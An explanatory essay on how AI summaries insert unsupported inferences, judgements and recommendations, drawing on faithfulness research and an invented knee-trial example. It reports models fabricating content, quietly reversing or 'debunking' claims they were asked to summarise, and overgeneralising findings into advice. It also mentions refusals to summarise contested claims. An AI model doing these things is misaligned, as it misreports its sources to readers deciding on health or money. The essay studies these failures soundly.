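# When AI Summaries Become Advice: Inserted Judgements in General-Purpose Systems

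## What a summary can add to its source

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one, its source, which may be a document, a conversation or a set of texts. In the position paper *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) defined a summary as a "reductive transformation of source text" that selects or generalises what is important in the original. Someone has to decide what is important and to whom, and Sparck Jones thought a general-purpose summary, good for every reader and every use, was an illusion.

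People now hand much of this work to general-purpose systems, which are AI systems that companies offer for many tasks rather than one stated use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information, and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Both figures include uses other than summarising. A closer measure comes from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. It found that 36% of people who use chatbots for news do so to summarise complicated stories.

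People usually read a summary instead of its source, so they seldom have anything to check it against. This does little harm if the summary only shortens the source. But if it adds explanations, judgements or recommendations, someone deciding about a treatment, an investment or a contract may think these came from the source.

### Writing new text

Many older programs summarised by extraction, copying key sentences that they picked out by word counts, position and cue phrases. The result often read badly, but its sentences came from the source. A large language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a source and an instruction to summarise it, the model produces a new text one word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the source, the instruction, the words so far and the patterns the model learned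 in training. The procedure does not keep what comes from the source separate from what comes from training.

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, measured how much of a summary's wording is absent from its source. They had five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) write very short summaries of some 35,000 biomedical abstracts. Depending on the model, an average of 33–40% of the words in a summary and 88–93% of the three-word sequences did not appear in the abstract. The figures were higher, at 46% and 95%, for researchers' own summaries of the same papers. New wording alone therefore doesn't indicate a problem, since a good paraphrase consists largely of new wording.

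Rewriting can, however, add material that isn't in the source. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that nudges a model towards pairs of adjacent words from the source. The summaries became substantially more faithful by human and automatic scoring and stayed as readable as before, though their phrasing was somewhat less original. If closer copying makes a summary more faithful, free rewriting presumably introduced some of the unfaithful material.

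Human summarisers also add material that isn't in the source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They report that people more often added outside material deliberately, to give context, while models more often fabricated it. On five-point scales, raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but found GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly more coherent. These gaps are modest, but they are still a problem for readers without the source, who can judge how smoothly a summary reads but not how closely it follows the original.

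### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true. A faithful statement can be false, because the source may be wrong, and a summary can add a true statement that the source doesn't support.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a model's summary of a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although the year appeared nowhere in the article. Researchers had not agreed on whether to tolerate true additions like this one; Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve the summary. Few additions would qualify in the systems they tested, because over 90% of the material from outside the source articles was wrong. But the models first trained on large general collections of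 text had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that the question becomes more pressing as models absorb more knowledge.

The opposite case is a faithful summary of a false claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a summariser should report a controversial claim as written and not quietly correct it. They built 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair shared a template, but one made a central claim that agreed with what models generally learn in training, and the other made one that conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the agreeing claims faithfully about 99% of the time and the conflicting ones 67% of the time. Many of its failures were refusals, which readers can see. It is harder to notice when a summary inserts a word such as "falsely" or "debunked", or reverses the claim. One version of the open-weight model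 Tulu-3 reversed the claim in 47% of its summaries on safety-related topics. To address the worry that faithful summaries will spread falsehoods, Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary with a separate, explicit disclaimer, which lets the reader see both the claim and the objection.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a strict reading of "supports" in its instructions to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of another. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it (entailment means, roughly, that the claim must be true if the source is). The judge accepts paraphrase but must fail a sentence if it contains an unsupported inference or if there is any doubt.

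An inserted judgement is any claim, evaluation or recommendation that a summary conveys but its source does not. It may still be true or sensible. The definition uses "conveys" rather than "states" because a summary can leave an impression that none of its sentences states.

### One trial, six summaries

An invented example shows how these additions differ. Suppose that the source reads as follows:

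> In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with knee pain, the group given supervised exercise scored 0.6 points lower on a 10-point pain scale than the group given a leaflet. Thirty-one people dropped out, most of them from the exercise group. The authors want a longer trial.

Here are six one-sentence summaries of it, also invented.

| Kind | Summary |
|---|---|
| Restatement | In a 12-week trial, adults with knee pain scored 0.6 points lower on a 10-point pain scale with supervised exercise than with a leaflet; 31 of 240 dropped out, mostly from the exercise group, and the authors want a longer trial. |
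| Supplied inference | The exercise group scored 0.6 points lower for knee pain than the leaflet group, but people left because the exercises hurt. |
| Overgeneralisation | Exercise reduces knee pain. |
| Omission | In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with knee pain, the supervised exercise group scored 0.6 points lower on a 10-point pain scale than the leaflet group, and the authors want a longer trial. |
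| Framing | In a 12-week trial, supervised exercise gave adults with knee pain only a marginal benefit over a leaflet. |
| Recommendation | People with knee pain should consider supervised exercise. |

The restatement adds nothing, though a reader without the source has to take even that on trust.

A supplied inference is a conclusion that the summariser drew, from the source or from outside knowledge, and reported as if the source had stated it. The trial report gives the number of dropouts and the group that most of them left, but not why they left. Pain is a plausible reason, since NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, tells clinicians to warn people with osteoarthritis, a common cause of knee pain, that their joints may hurt more when they start exercising. *Good Life with osteoArthritis in Denmark (GLA:D™)* covers 931 patients who left a national programme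 of education and supervised exercise for hip and knee osteoarthritis, some before it began. The most common reasons were a change of mind (23%), being unable to attend or manage the treatment (16%), a decision to seek other treatment (15%) and illness in the patient or the family (14%). Those who left had started with more pain than those who stayed, so pain may have played some part. But a summary that said people dropped out of the trial because the exercises hurt would still be presenting a guess. A reader without the source could not tell, because the guess is worded like a finding, and a reader with some medical knowledge would find it easier to believe.

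"Exercise reduces knee pain" is an overgeneralisation, a claim broader than the one in the source. It omits the supervision, the leaflet, the 12 weeks, the size of the effect and the past tense that tied the result to these 240 people. A reader may suspect that the sentence rests on a particular study but cannot recover that study's limits. The broad claim is also disputed. *Exercise for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2024), a Cochrane review of 139 trials, concluded that exercise probably reduces pain in the short term, by an amount of uncertain clinical importance. A later overview in the journal *RMD Open* found small, short-lived effects on knee pain, with very low certainty, according to BMJ Group's *Findings of evidence overview question its universal promotion as first line treatment*. NICE's committee, by contrast, saw a clinically important benefit. The words "reduces knee pain" put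 the summary's reader on one side of this dispute on the strength of a single trial.

Even with the dropouts omitted, every word of the sentence is faithful to the source, and a judge following the instructions in *Averaging Bias* should pass it. Yet the 31 people who left were 13% of the 240 participants. If exercise was not helping them, the scores of those who stayed would make the treatment look better than it was. Every summary has to leave things out, but an omission amounts to an inserted judgement when what remains suggests something that the full source would not, in this case that the trial ran smoothly. A reader used to clinical trials might think to ask about dropouts, but nothing in the sentence would prompt most readers to do so.

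Framing is selection, emphasis or wording that favours one interpretation of the same facts. Omitting the dropouts is framing by selection, and "only a marginal benefit" is framing by wording. The source reports a benefit of 0.6 points without describing it as large or small. Outside knowledge could justify the phrase. The Cochrane reviewers took 12 points on a 100-point scale as the smallest change in pain that matters to patients, and 0.6 on a 10-point scale corresponds to 6, half of that. Another summariser could have called the same result "a measurable benefit". Readers can tell that "only" and "marginal" are evaluations but not whether the trial's authors made them, and without the 0.6 they cannot form their own view.

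Whether such a verdict is out of place depends on the kind of summary. Sparck Jones distinguished informative summaries, which convey the content of a source, from critical ones, which review its merits. "Only a marginal benefit" would be appropriate in a critical summary, at least if it were presented as the summariser's own judgement. Someone who types "summarise this" into a chatbot has not specified which kind they want.

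The recommendation departs furthest from the trial report, which recommends only a longer trial. It nearly matches guidance from NICE, which asks clinicians to consider supervised exercise sessions for people with osteoarthritis, a narrower group than people with knee pain. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee also weighed the general health benefits of exercise and its better safety record than common treatments such as painkillers. One 12-week comparison with a leaflet could not supply those reasons. The recommendation may therefore be decent advice, with support elsewhere, and still be unfaithful to the trial report. The word "should" marks it as advice, but nothing in the summary shows that the advice didn't come from the trial report. A summary could easily make this clear by reporting the trial first and then attributing the guidance to NICE.

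### Three separate questions

Three questions about sentences like these are easily confused: what the summary added, whether the addition changes what the reader does, and whether anyone should be answerable for it as advice.

Answering the first question requires only a comparison of the two texts, with no evidence from readers. That comparison can be hard, as the omission shows.

The second kind of test needs readers. Sparck Jones proposed one for librarians who choose books from summaries of reviews. The summaries are good if the librarians buy the same books they would have bought from the full reviews. For the knee trial, an experimenter could give some people the source and others one of the six summaries, then ask whether they would join an exercise class. A larger addition need not have a larger effect. The summary with the omission inserts no words and might well persuade someone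 to sign up, while the one with the recommendation would change little for a person who already exercises. Sparck Jones warned that such a study would need careful sampling and perhaps large numbers, because other things, such as a book's price, also affect decisions.

Experiments alone cannot settle the third question. In the ordinary sense, advice tells or signals to someone what to do. Legal definitions are narrower and differ by field, and medical regulators also look at a product's intended use, as shown by its maker's claims, instructions and design. The wording of a sentence is a poor guide to who should answer for it. "Exercise reduces knee pain" contains no instruction, but it may work as one for a person with a sore knee who is wondering whether to join a class. If the user had pasted in NICE's guideline instead of the trial report, a sentence very like the recommendation would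 have been a faithful summary of NICE's advice.

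## Faithfulness and the inferences a summariser supplies

To tell whether a summary has added something, we need a rule for what its source supports. Researchers usually call a summary faithful if its source logically entails every sentence in it, meaning that none of them could be false while the source is true. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition.

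The rule allows some inferences. In the invented knee trial, 240 adults took part and 31 dropped out, so the source entails that 209 stayed, although that number doesn't appear in it. The source doesn't entail that people left because the exercises hurt, since that explanation could be wrong even if everything in the trial report is true.

Entailment also permits any amount of omission. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that a program could get a perfect score by copying the source's first sentence, since a source entails each of its own sentences. They recommended combining entailment with a comparison to a human summary. Still, entailment matched human judgements of faithfulness better than the other measures they tried. The scores of an automatic entailment classifier had a correlation of 0.43 with those judgements, compared with less than 0.20 for the usual measures of word overlap.

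### Distortions and imports

Researchers call generated text that the source does not support a "hallucination". Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it distorts the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. In one article they used, about the London mayoral race, Sadiq Khan appears as the Conservative candidate's likely rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the name and the office both appear in the article, but the article does not say that Khan had held the office. Another system changed the first name of the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, to "Nigel", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. The year 2016 is also extrinsic because the article does not give it, even though it is correct.

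Their annotators marked four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles, along with the summaries BBC journalists had written for the same articles. Between 17% and 20% of the systems' summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, and between 63% and 72% an extrinsic one. The journalists distorted the article less often, in 7.4% of summaries, but more often added information that wasn't in it. In all, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained at least one of the two kinds of hallucination.

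That figure reflects the data set as much as the habits of journalists. Each "summary" was the article's introductory sentence, which its writer expected people to read with the rest, and which often contained facts that the rest did not repeat. Some of the failures also look harmless. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" goes beyond the source without harming any reader.

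The distinction shows where an addition came from, which is of limited help in deciding whether to accept it. "Nigel" and "2016" fall into the same category, although "Nigel" is a blunder and a well-informed reader could have supplied "2016". A definition that separates them has to account for what people know besides the source.

### A label for outside knowledge

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer such a definition in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They write D for the source document, E for knowledge of the outside world and s for a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s means "s is false", and D ∪ E is the document and the outside knowledge taken together. E does not include knowledge of language, so a reader who relies on grammar, the meanings of words and the conventions of conversation is not, by their definition, going outside the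 document.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | The summary repeats that officials in Moscow opened a jet's "black box" on Friday. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | The source reports that Osaka, too, got a world championship without a bidding process. The summary remarks that this is not the first time. |
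| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | The source reports six green jackets. The summary reports six Masters wins. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The source describes a record number of holes-in-one in a day by all players. The summary credits one player with tying the record. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The source describes José Aldo's eighth title defence. The summary makes it his opponent's. |
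| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different labels | A factory moved because of "protests in 2007". The year may date the protests, as in the source, or the move. |

The green jacket comes from a news story that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear one in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. The summary credits Nicklaus with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Nothing in the story connects the jackets with winning the tournament, so D ⊭ s. But people who follow golf know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket. Once E includes this fact, six jackets mean six wins, and D ∪ E ⊨ s.

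A golfer might read the sentence as a plain paraphrase, while someone who has never watched the game might suspect it was invented. Earlier benchmarks mostly left annotators to decide how much common knowledge to allow. In one of them, Ding and colleagues found a summary that described a list of authors as the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, although the source mentioned only the prize's 46th year. All the original annotators had accepted the sentence, though a reader would have to look up which year was the 46th.

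Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI applied the labels to 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. When the document did not support a sentence, they searched the web and could use the out-dependent label only if they cited a reliable page. A second annotator reviewed each label, and five LLM judges flagged possible mistakes among the less contentious ones.

The annotators found explicit support for 61% of the sentences and implicit support for 13%. Another 9% were out-dependent, and about 15% were unfaithful, mostly through fabrication rather than contradiction. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The models wrote the out-dependent sentences even though they had been instructed to use only the text of the passage.

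Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, at 3%. GPT-5, a newer model, had 6%, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had 32%. But GPT-5 tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the largest share of sentences that were out-dependent or ambiguous, at 16%. A model with more background knowledge has more it can add to a summary, as Maynez and colleagues' results had suggested five years earlier.

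How faithful GPT-5 appears therefore depends heavily on how one treats that 16%. Summaries in the benchmark averaged five sentences, and an unfaithful sentence did little to predict the next one, so it is roughly right to treat sentences as independent. If a GPT-5 summary also has five sentences, the chance that none is unfaithful is about 73%, and the chance that none is unfaithful, out-dependent or ambiguous is about 29%. People seldom judge whole summaries so strictly. According to *Averaging Bias*, human labels follow the average of a summary's sentences more closely than the rule that one bad sentence spoils the whole.

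### Why automatic checkers miss these sentences

Ding and colleagues also tested fifteen automatic detectors, counting variants. On sentences that were clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful, the best was GPT-5 with access to the web pages the annotators had saved. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 83.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and a quarter of the sentences it flagged were faithful. The best model trained specifically to detect hallucinations had a balanced accuracy of 66.1%.

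The out-dependent sentences were much harder. All the general-purpose models that Ding and colleagues tried as judges found few of them, and GPT-5 labelled most of them faithful. Giving it the saved web pages made its out-dependent labels more reliable but did not help it find more such sentences. Ding and colleagues suspect that the judges don't recognise when a sentence calls for outside knowledge. This is plausible, because a judge that learned about green jackets in training is like the golfer, who sees no gap between the story and the summary. If the summariser and the judge learned from similar text, the judge is likely to overlook what the summariser supplied.

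The finer labels do have a practical use, because a person could trust the sentences marked as explicitly supported and check only the rest. When Ding and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, again giving it the web pages, it marked over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

One of the annotation rules accepts claims that the source does not entail. If a source quotes someone by name, Ding and colleagues let the summary state the content of the quotation as fact, much as academics rely on a citation. They treat anonymous statements as uncertain and require the summary to convey that uncertainty. Suppose an article quotes a named analyst, Anna Berg, as saying that some shares are cheap. Her statement does not entail that they are, but a summary could leave out Berg, state that the shares are cheap and still count as supported. For someone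 about to buy the shares, that omission might matter more than most fabrications.

### Conclusions that are only probable

A text either entails a statement or does not, but many everyday inferences are only likely. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied such inferences in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, using summaries of short conversations by two models from 2023, GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B. In one conversation, Greg greets Betsy with "honey", says work will run late and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy replies that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary refers to "their son Johnny", although neither of them has called Johnny a son. Johnny very likely is their son, but he could be a grandson, or the child of only one of them.

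Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, one that rests on indirect evidence in the conversation. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Greg, for example, has no reason to tell Betsy whose child Johnny is. A summariser who fills in such gaps will often be right.

Such inferences are not always right, and the conversation may not show which ones are. In another of their examples, Peyton asks for a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible, but people also say "honey" to a partner, as Greg does.

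Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two newer models' summaries, but only 1% of those in summaries by BART, an older model trained specially for summarising. These are shares of errors, not of summaries, and part of the difference comes from BART's many cruder mistakes. Over half of BART's errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for the newer models. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, a lower share than for any of the older models. So the summaries had improved, but a larger share of the remaining errors looked reasonable.

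This made the errors harder to catch. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent with the conversation it summarised, its balanced accuracy was 73% on the older models' summaries but 60% on those of GPT-4 and Alpaca. Asking about each type of error separately, with a few worked examples, raised its balanced accuracy on the newer models' summaries to 70%.

In Ding and colleagues' scheme, "their son" would count as fabricated. General knowledge about couples and kindergartens makes the claim probable, but D ∪ E ⊨ s requires certainty. The scheme therefore puts a guess that is right nineteen times out of twenty in the same class as invention. Sensible annotators will be tempted to treat the two differently, but the definitions set no threshold for how likely a guess must be.

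Ferracane and colleagues think the answer depends on the setting. They regard circumstantial inferences as often reasonable, and sometimes useful, in summaries of casual conversation. But they note that inferring diabetes when a doctor and patient talk about blood sugar is more consequential than inferring a family relationship. The summariser reasons in much the same way in both cases, picking the most likely explanation for what people said, but the cases differ in how much harm a mistake can do and how likely someone is to correct it. Greg and Betsy would notice at once if a summary got their relationship to Johnny wrong, but a doctor who was not in the room and reads the clinical note months later may take the diabetes as established.

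### Sentences with two defensible verdicts

Koupaee and colleagues start from the disagreements that such sentences cause. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation and is faithful under at least one but unfaithful under another. They sort the causes into 16 types. Four involve implicit reasoning, eight involve the meaning of words and sentences, three involve lost or muddled context, and one covers everything else.

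Their guidelines for annotators include examples of each. A source announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those days. This is a deduction, as the source does not mention closures. Another summary says that a festival with 50,000 visitors will "significantly boost local business", which adds a common-sense premise about crowds and spending. In the example of a context problem, an expert describes a hypothetical cyberattack, explicitly as a worst case, and the summary presents it as a warning that millions could lose power.

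Professional linguists applied the 16 types to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decision on each. They judged 131 sentences (17%) ambiguous. Of these, 29% involved implicit reasoning, 29% meaning and 34% context.

This looks very different from the benchmark of Ding and colleagues, where fewer than 1% of sentences were ambiguous. Much of the difference arises because Ding and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous only when it or its source has several readings. They class inferences as implicitly supported or out-dependent, and these two categories together made up 22% of their sentences. Under either scheme, careful people might disagree about roughly a fifth of the sentences, although the texts and the models differed.

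Language models can sometimes find these sentences. Koupaee and colleagues had copies of a model argue over whether a summary was faithful, assigning half of them to each side at the start. They classed the summary as ambiguous when both sides produced sound arguments. This method had a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 59.3% when they only gave the model the list of types.

### When the missing premise is a value

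Value-based inference, one of the four types of implicit reasoning, comes especially close to advice. The summariser combines something in the source with an unstated assumption about what is good, right or proper. Koupaee and colleagues limit these assumptions to moral, ethical or societal beliefs and ideals that guide people's attitudes or actions.

Their example is a report of a conference speech in which a chief executive calls a rival's new phone "a glorified paperweight" and mimes throwing it into a bin. Some in the audience gasp, and others chuckle uncomfortably. According to the summary, people widely viewed the ridicule as unprofessional and damaging to the company's reputation. The summariser reaches this verdict by combining the mockery in the source with an unstated premise that executives should treat competitors with respect. It then presents the verdict as a fact about public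 opinion, so a reader would have no reason to think that the disapproval came from the summariser.

How often does this happen? The appendix to *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* lists a single value-based inference, against 30 common-sense inferences and 29 deductions. (The counts for all the types add up to 155, not 131, so they don't match the percentages in the main text. There is one value-based case either way.)

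These counts may understate how often summaries contain value judgements. The sample consists of meetings, and the annotators were looking for sentences that were hard to check, so a judgement that plainly lacked support could be classed as an ordinary error and left out. The category is also narrow. In one example from the guidelines, a summary calls a red canvas that sold for $3 million "simplistic" and its price "outrageously high". The guidelines class this as a subjective interpretation of objective facts, under the residual type, which has ten cases.

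In another summary, a phone with a 20% faster processor and two more hours of battery life is "a significant upgrade". Koupaee and colleagues instruct annotators not to treat this as a value-based inference, because the technology industry has accepted standards for what counts as better. That seems right for "upgrade" but less convincing for "significant". Someone deciding whether to replace a working phone wants to know whether the improvement is significant, and that depends on what they use a phone for. Koupaee and colleagues did not count evaluative language across all the types, so their study cannot show how common it was.

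Adding a set V of value assumptions to Ding and colleagues' notation helps to show what is special about these cases. Take the claim, s, that the exercise classes in the knee trial are worth joining. The source, D, reports a difference of 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. Outside knowledge, E, includes the Cochrane reviewers' view that a difference starts to matter to patients at about twice that size. D and E together do not settle whether a small improvement justifies 12 weeks of classes. The claim follows only with a further premise in V, such as that any relief is worth a few hours a week, so D ∪ E ⊭ s, while D ∪ E ∪ V ⊨ s.

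Ding and colleagues' annotators could check the fact about the green jacket on a web page, but no web page can establish what relief is worth to a particular patient. Two people who agree on everything in D and E may reach opposite conclusions because one has small children and the other has just retired. A summariser who supplies the premise in V therefore makes part of the reader's decision, whereas supplying the fact about the jacket saves the reader a search.

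Existing labels fit such sentences poorly. An annotator could label "People with knee pain should consider supervised exercise" as out-dependent, citing NICE's guidance, or as fabricated, because that guidance covers a narrower group. Ding and colleagues also have a label for sentences without factual content, such as an offer to tell the reader more. An annotator who thought that a recommendation states no fact might use that label, which would exclude the sentence from scoring.

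### A ban on inference

Forbidding inference is the simplest remedy, but it is not enough to keep unsupported material out of summaries. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." in the prompt for its public ranking of models. The models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and Vectara's own detector judges the results. Well over a year after the first version of the ranking, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 still produced unsupported material in more than 10% of their summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 13.6%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model. These rates cover whole summaries, so they are not comparable with Ding and colleagues' rates for sentences. They also don't separate inferences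 from inventions.

Vectara remarks that several of the models with high rates are "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other evidence on such models is mixed. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three of them with eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to reason, on eight collections of texts. GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness on automatic measures, but giving a reasoning model a larger thinking budget did not reliably improve its summaries and could make them less faithful. Yuan and Zhang note that summarising requires compression rather than the derivation used in mathematical problems, and they warn that extra reasoning can lead to over-elaboration.

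They also found that the methods whose summaries most resembled the human ones tended to be the least faithful, with a correlation of −0.69 between the two scores. If the human summaries in some of these collections contain outside material, as the BBC journalists' did, a system that imitates them closely will score worse on faithfulness. The correlation therefore need not mean that good writing requires invention.

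Newer models show a similar pattern in a different kind of test. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' answers with a reference world whose facts the researchers know. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made slightly fewer mistakes about what they could read directly from the context, but more on causal questions, which required them to work out what would happen. Sonnet's error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 24.0%, and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. The researchers hypothesise that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make up plausible intermediate steps. They did not test summarising, but a summariser that explains why patients left a trial makes a similar inference.

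Even if a ban on every inference worked, it would remove many sentences that nobody objects to. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) includes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the source never gives the number and it had to be counted. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, such a ban would exclude the 13% of sentences with implicit support as well as the 9% that were out-dependent.

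Under strict rules, the 61% of sentences with explicit support would survive, so critics go a little too far when they sometimes suggest that summaries would become unusable. But a summary of the Nicklaus story could then mention only six green jackets, and a reader who did not follow golf would not know that they represented six Masters wins. Readers who turned to a summary because they found the source hard to understand would lose the most.

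### Permission to infer

Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a summary, and they base this view on what good human writers do. A writer has to understand the game to produce a lively sports report, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. On this view, "Masters champion" improves the summary in the green jacket example.

The difficulty is to say where the permission ends. Suppose that a summary may include any sentence that the source and outside knowledge together entail. If outside knowledge alone entails a sentence, then so does outside knowledge combined with any source whatever. In symbols, if E ⊨ s, then D ∪ E ⊨ s for every D. A summary of the knee trial could consist entirely of true statements about the Battle of Waterloo. (Ding and colleagues avoid this problem because they only label out-dependent sentences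 and do not recommend accepting them.)

An obvious repair is to require that the source contribute something, so that E alone does not entail the sentence, but this still allows far too much. Waterloo would fail, and six Masters wins would pass, because the number comes from the story and the meaning of the jacket from outside. But if a patient tells a doctor about two blood-sugar readings that are both above a medical textbook's threshold for diabetes, the readings are in D and the threshold is in E. Together they might well entail a diagnosis that neither person made or mentioned. A summary that stated the diagnosis would satisfy the rule for the same reason that six Masters wins does.

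Outside knowledge can also go out of date. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a summary gives July 2013 as the date of a factory's last explosion. The source mentions that explosion but not whether it was the last. Even if the claim was true when a model's training ended, a later explosion could make it false by the time someone reads the summary.

The rule also fails when the source conflicts with outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues assume that this never happens, and they need the assumption because in standard logic contradictory premises entail everything. But people often ask for summaries of texts that contain errors or unpopular claims. Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes reverse such claims, which shows what can happen when a summariser favours its own knowledge over the source.

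If neither rule works, a summariser can still make its inferences visible. "Nicklaus has six green jackets, the prize for winning the Masters" shows the reader both the fact and the explanation. "The patient reported two high blood-sugar readings; neither speaker mentioned diabetes" gives a doctor a reason to investigate without recording a diagnosis that nobody made. But a summary that marked every small inference, such as that a street festival means closed streets, would soon be longer than its source. It seems reasonable to leave an inference unmarked if the people in the source would find it obvious and little depends on it. By that test, a diagnosis should be marked because much depends on it. A premise about what a patient's time is worth should be marked for the same reason, and because the people in the source would not find it obvious.

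## How findings become general claims and recommendations

Most readers want to know how a trial's results apply to them, but the trial reports only what happened to its participants. A summary that drops the limits on a result can seem to tell readers what to expect, as "Exercise reduces knee pain" did for the invented trial. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often chatbots drop such limits. They also counted how often a summary turned a finding into a recommendation, the change closest to advice.

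They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four of which were popular in early 2024 and six of which they tested in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals with a wider range, such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of full medical articles. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95 (1 would be perfect).

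### Three ways to broaden a result

The coders looked for generics, changes of tense and recommendations.

A generic is a present-tense generalisation without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". For example, "Children like sweets" does not specify whether some, most or all children do. In one of the abstracts, patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days if they took aspirin than if they took enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. The open-weight model LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this finding into the generic claim that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations, omitting the osteoarthritis, the 90-day period and any mention of the patients.

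Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these early beats. Changing "did" to "does" turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about anyone who drinks coffee.

The last change is from describing a result to guiding action. In a third abstract, researchers wrote that their results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", meaning for people who already have heart disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients. Peters and Chin-Yee treat this as a broader claim because researchers may avoid recommendations when they lack the evidence for them. These researchers had already come close to making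 a recommendation, and Claude added "should" and "preferred".

### What the headline figures count

Peters and Chin-Yee call a conclusion "generalised" if it has any of these three features and "restricted" if it has none. They use the term "specific overgeneralisation" when a summary has a generalised conclusion and its source does not. Their overall figure is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus the number of sources with them. Some summaries narrow their source instead, so this figure equals the number of broadened summaries minus the number of narrowed ones.

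The table gives the results for the newer models on the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened, simple prompt | Narrowed, simple prompt | Overall, simple prompt | Overall, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45 | 60 |
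| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Only 80 of these abstracts had restricted conclusions, so LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 that it could have broadened.

Across all the prompts, the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported this as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. This overgeneralises the result, because the 73% came from one model with one prompt, and the coders judged whether a claim was broader than its source, not whether it was wrong.

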